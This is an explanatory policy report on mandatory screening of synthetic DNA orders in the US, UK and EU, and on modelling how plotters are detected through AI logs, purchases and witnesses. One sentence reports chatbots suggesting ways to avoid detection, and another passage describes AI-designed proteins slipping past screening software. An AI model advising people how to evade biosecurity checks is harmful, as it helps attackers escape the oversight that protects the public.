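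In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check who their customers are and what they order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law that would require manufacturers to screen orders and keep records. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. AI companies have an obvious interest in a duty that falls on another industry, but the manufacturers would have to do the screening and recordkeeping themselves.

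### From order to report

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The supplier's software compares her order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It finds a match, so the supplier's staff look more closely at who she is and why she wants the gene.

Under American and British guidance, the researcher should already have told the supplier about the match and shown that she has a legitimate use for the material, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The supplier should verify every customer's identity, even when an order has no match. British suppliers should also ask customers to update their details every 18 months and, for some organisms, to prove that they may legally have the sequence. The researcher gets her gene if her answers are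 satisfactory; otherwise, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

Screening a DNA order is easier than reviewing a flagged AI conversation, because a buyer presumably wants the viral DNA they order, while a person who asks about a virus may only be curious. DNA suppliers also have far fewer customers than a popular chatbot, and most of those customers work at institutions the supplier can contact. The checks are less intrusive too, since staff examine the order and the buyer's credentials rather than months of private conversation.

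### Which rules are binding?

For years, screening in the United States was voluntary. The health department published its first guidance for suppliers in 2010, and in 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.

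The new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government previously relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take effect in stages and reach full force in October 2027. Institutions that break them can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

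The American policy requires reporting, the step that failed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when OpenAI had no duty to tell the police about a user who alarmed its staff. The operator of a verified screening system must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier must report any concern it can't resolve. Companies therefore have much less freedom to withhold a worrying case, although officials still have to act on the reports.

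But the policy is binding only as a condition of federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, and a lone attacker would presumably have none either. Suppliers with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

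Only Congress can close that gap nationally. Mehta and Hopkins describe a Senate bill, S. 3741, as the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier, no matter who the buyer is. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

The United Kingdom's screening rules are voluntary. The technology department's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic nucleic acids. In July 2026, the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) warned that technology was developing faster than traditional policy could adapt. In August, ministers were considering legislation that would require checks on customers and reports to the authorities, according to *UK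 plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. The same story reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had chosen to disband the technology department.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to screening. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and adds that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. The ratio is less precise than it looks, because the estimated benefit must depend heavily on the likelihood of a serious attack, which nobody knows well. A minister said in a written answer to Parliament that the technology department had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, to present its own cost-benefit study (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

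The European Union is closer to a general legal duty to screen but has not adopted one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require all businesses selling or making synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit them and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Both the European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that the member states' ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026.

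Some member states have their own rules. France has added synthetic DNA and RNA to its lists of regulated dangerous material but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that the standard does not oblige any country to adopt it.

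None of these three jurisdictions yet has a general law requiring every supplier to screen every order. Many large suppliers screen anyway, and foreign companies have a reason to join them because American customers account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. A law covering all American buyers would be much more likely to do this than one tied to research grants.

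### What published tests have found

In 2006 British journalists bought a short piece of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted them adequately. The fragment was harmless, and the purchase predates most of the industry's current safeguards, so it is poor evidence of how suppliers behave now. The purchase helped persuade companies to set common standards.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested the screening software rather than the suppliers. They used AI tools to design altered versions of proteins of concern, entirely on a computer, and checked whether screening programs recognised them. The programs missed some. After their developers updated them, they did considerably better but still weren't perfect. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it mattered that researchers had recognised the problem early,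 and expected that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous would be harder.

This weakness matters less for a lone amateur than for a skilled group. Redesigning a protein so that it still works is specialist research and requires different software from a chatbot. An amateur is more likely to choose a known agent, which screening handles best. Still, Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at several universities have warned that AI could help people design sequences that escape screening. A list of known threats will therefore need regular revision. NIST is due to maintain one and to test screening software and suppliers.

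No published test appears to follow a suspicious order from the supplier to a police investigation. This omission is serious because a system that recognises nearly every dangerous sequence can still fail if nobody reads the report.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes the industry will reach by 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second target applies to the companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all companies would both check a dangerous order and recognise it (0.8 × 0.9). The chance of catching an attacker could be higher or lower, depending on those companies' market share and whether the attacker tries more than one company.

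Joshua and colleagues also want governments and companies to withhold information that would show an attacker which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes the system hard for the public to judge. Governments should publish an overall success rate without identifying the companies that failed.

### Nuclear, chemical, explosive and biological purchases

Nuclear plots are the easiest kind to detect through purchases. Private individuals have no lawful use for the material at the core of a nuclear weapon, and governments guard it and account for it closely. An attempt by anyone to buy it would be alarming, and no amount of advice can produce a weapon without it. Locally run AI models therefore change very little here. Radioactive sources for a cruder radiological device are more common because hospitals and industry use them, but their owners generally need a licence,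 so the authorities at least know who is allowed to have them.

Chemical purchases vary much more in how much a seller can learn from them. An international treaty restricts the best-known chemical weapons and some of their ingredients. A few of these ingredients have hardly any civilian uses, so an order for one is a strong warning. But industry also uses many toxic chemicals in enormous quantities, and a seller can learn little from an order for one of these unless the customer or the circumstances are odd.

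Attempts to make explosives are even harder to detect through purchases, because some of the materials have ordinary uses in farming, industry or the home. British and EU law requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals used to make explosives, so detection depends largely on whether a shop assistant or online marketplace notices something wrong. These weak signals matter a great deal because lack of training does little to stop people from making bombs.

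Buying laboratory equipment is usually a weak signal of a biological plot, because schools, breweries and hospitals buy most of the same equipment. An order for DNA from a dangerous pathogen is a much stronger signal, because few people have a reason to want it and software can recognise it. Governments also control who may hold many of the most dangerous organisms. The EESC (2026), a body that advises the EU's institutions, recommends treating biological products of concern more like the ingredients of illegal drugs, with licences for the people allowed to receive them. An order from someone without a licence would then be suspicious in itself.

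The number of lawful buyers explains most of these differences. Suppose, using invented figures, that one plotter a year buys a product that 500 laboratories also buy. Investigators could look into every customer. If a million households bought the product, investigators couldn't check them all and would need some other reason to single out the plotter. Stricter screening doesn't solve this problem for common goods, because it would mostly generate reports about lawful buyers such as gardeners and cleaners.

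Even so, a purchase of something with ordinary uses can occasionally expose a plot. In 2018 a CIA tip about online purchases led German police to a man in Cologne who was planning a bombing. He had already made ricin, a plant toxin, by the time they stopped him.

### A legitimate buyer can still be dangerous

Even a perfect check on the product and the buyer would not reveal the buyer's intent. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill. They had bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier, and their commune's medical laboratory gave the purchase a plausible explanation. Investigators uncovered the plot only after the attack.

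The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five people in the United States, was an army scientist with authorised access to the bacteria. He died before any trial, and some people still doubt his guilt. If he was responsible, the authorities would have learned nothing from screening his purchases, because his employer supplied what he needed for his job. The state-linked scientists in Anthropic's biology cases would probably pass a supplier's check too.

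A lone amateur has no institution to vouch for him and no obvious professional reason to order pathogen DNA. Screening should therefore work better against him than against an insider, much as verified access to AI models does. He could impersonate someone else, but he would have to deceive a supplier who can call his supposed employer.

### Three chances to notice a plotter

The loss of one source of warnings matters less if others remain. Suppose that the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of learning about a plotter in time from his AI provider, 40 per cent from his purchases and 30 per cent from other people, such as a relative or somebody he asks for help. These probabilities are invented. If the three are independent, his chance of escaping all of them is

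0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336,

so the authorities detect him about 66 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when the probabilities change.

| Situation | Provider | Purchases | Other people | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, some human help | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 66% |
| Private model, some human help | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 58% |
| Private model replaces most human help | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 46% |
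| Private model replaces most human help, better checks on purchases | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 64% |

When no company can read the plotters' prompts, the number who escape rises from 34 to 42 out of 100. When they also no longer need most of their human helpers, it rises to 54. On these figures, losing most of the helpers matters more than losing the provider, because it adds 12 percentage points rather than eight.

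The authorities have a 40 per cent chance of catching someone through purchases in both the first and third situations, but overall detection depends more on those checks in the third. Without them, detection would fall from 66 to 44 per cent in the first situation and from 46 to 10 per cent in the third. "Detection shifts to procurement" is a fair description of this growing dependence, but purchase checks don't automatically make up for the warnings that have disappeared.

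Better procurement checks could make up for the lost warnings. Raising the procurement figure from 0.4 to 0.6 brings total detection back to 64 per cent, and about 0.63 would fully restore it. Raising the procurement figure by ten percentage points adds nine points to total detection when a private model has replaced most human help, but fewer than six when the plotter still uses a commercial service. Spending on purchase checks therefore becomes more valuable as the other warnings weaken.

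DNA screening alone couldn't raise the figure that far across all plots. If one plot in ten involved ordering synthetic DNA, and screening raised the chance of detecting those plots from 40 to 90 per cent, the average for all plots would rise by only five points, to 45 per cent. That improvement might still matter more than a larger one elsewhere, since a successful biological attack could kill far more people than a bomb. But to catch more bomb plots, a government has to improve reporting by chemical sellers.

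### What if the three chances are not independent?

Independence means that a plotter whose provider misses him is as likely as any other plotter to be noticed by sellers and relatives. Independence is unlikely, because a careful person tends to be careful about everything. In an extreme case, half of all plotters are so careful that nobody notices them, while the other half are careless and have a 40 per cent chance of detection through a provider, 80 per cent through purchases and 60 per cent through other people. The average chances are the same as in the first row of the table, but overall detection is only about 48 per cent.

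Removing the provider then lowers the overall chance of detection by less than two points, to 46 per cent, because sellers and relatives would have caught most of the careless plotters anyway. If plotters resemble these two groups, the table overstates both the chance of detection and how much private models reduce it.

The table may also understate the harm, because different kinds of evidence are more useful together. An odd purchase alone may not justify a search, but police who learn of one can ask an AI company for the buyer's conversations and may find that he has described a plan. If he runs the model at home, they have to search his home before they can read anything. Losing the provider can therefore make a tip from a shop less useful. Nobody has the data to say which of the two effects is larger.

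A model might also directly lower the chance of detection through purchases. The Star mentions an April 2026 New York Times investigation in which scientists questioned chatbots and some suggested ways to avoid detection. If such advice lowered the chance of detection through purchases from 40 to 30 per cent, the third row of the table would fall from 46 to 37 per cent. Sellers should therefore not rely only on warning signs that a plotter could learn to avoid. A check on whether the buyer has a real employer or a licence is harder to evade.

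### Did detection ever leave the physical world?

Sceptics can reply that nothing has shifted. ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022, so investigators have had chatbot logs for about four years. Before that, they caught plotters through purchases, informants, surveillance and luck. Someone studying chemistry textbooks at home in 1995 was as invisible to AI companies as someone running a private model is today. Mehta and Hopkins note that in 2006 a US government advisory board had already recommended concentrating on orders for synthetic DNA.

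In the example, a plotter from before 2022 belongs in the second row of the table, with no AI provider and a 58 per cent chance of detection. On this view, chatbot logs temporarily raised the police's chance of detecting a plotter by eight points, and using a private model only returns it to 58 per cent.

This is a good reply to the claim that losing provider logs is unprecedented, but a much weaker one to the third row. A textbook can't answer questions, so a reader who got stuck had to ask a person, search online or give up. Asking a person created a possible witness, and searching online usually left a record with some company. Asking a locally run model creates no witness and leaves no record with a company.

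Commercial chatbots also reduce contact with other people. If a plotter asks one for help and hardly talks to anyone, his chance of detection in the example is 57 per cent (with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1), almost the same as before chatbots existed, because the provider's monitoring roughly makes up for the lost witnesses. With a private model, he has few witnesses and no provider monitoring, and his chance of detection falls to 46 per cent. The added danger compared with the period before chatbots therefore comes from the combination of less contact with other people and the loss of provider monitoring.

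Practical difficulty can partly offset this in biology. The trial with 153 novices suggests that an amateur would fail many times, and he may have to order more materials after each failure. Every order gives a supplier another chance to notice him, if the supplier keeps records and compares new orders with old ones. Someone building a bomb may need far fewer purchases, so a seller who misses the first suspicious one may never get another chance.
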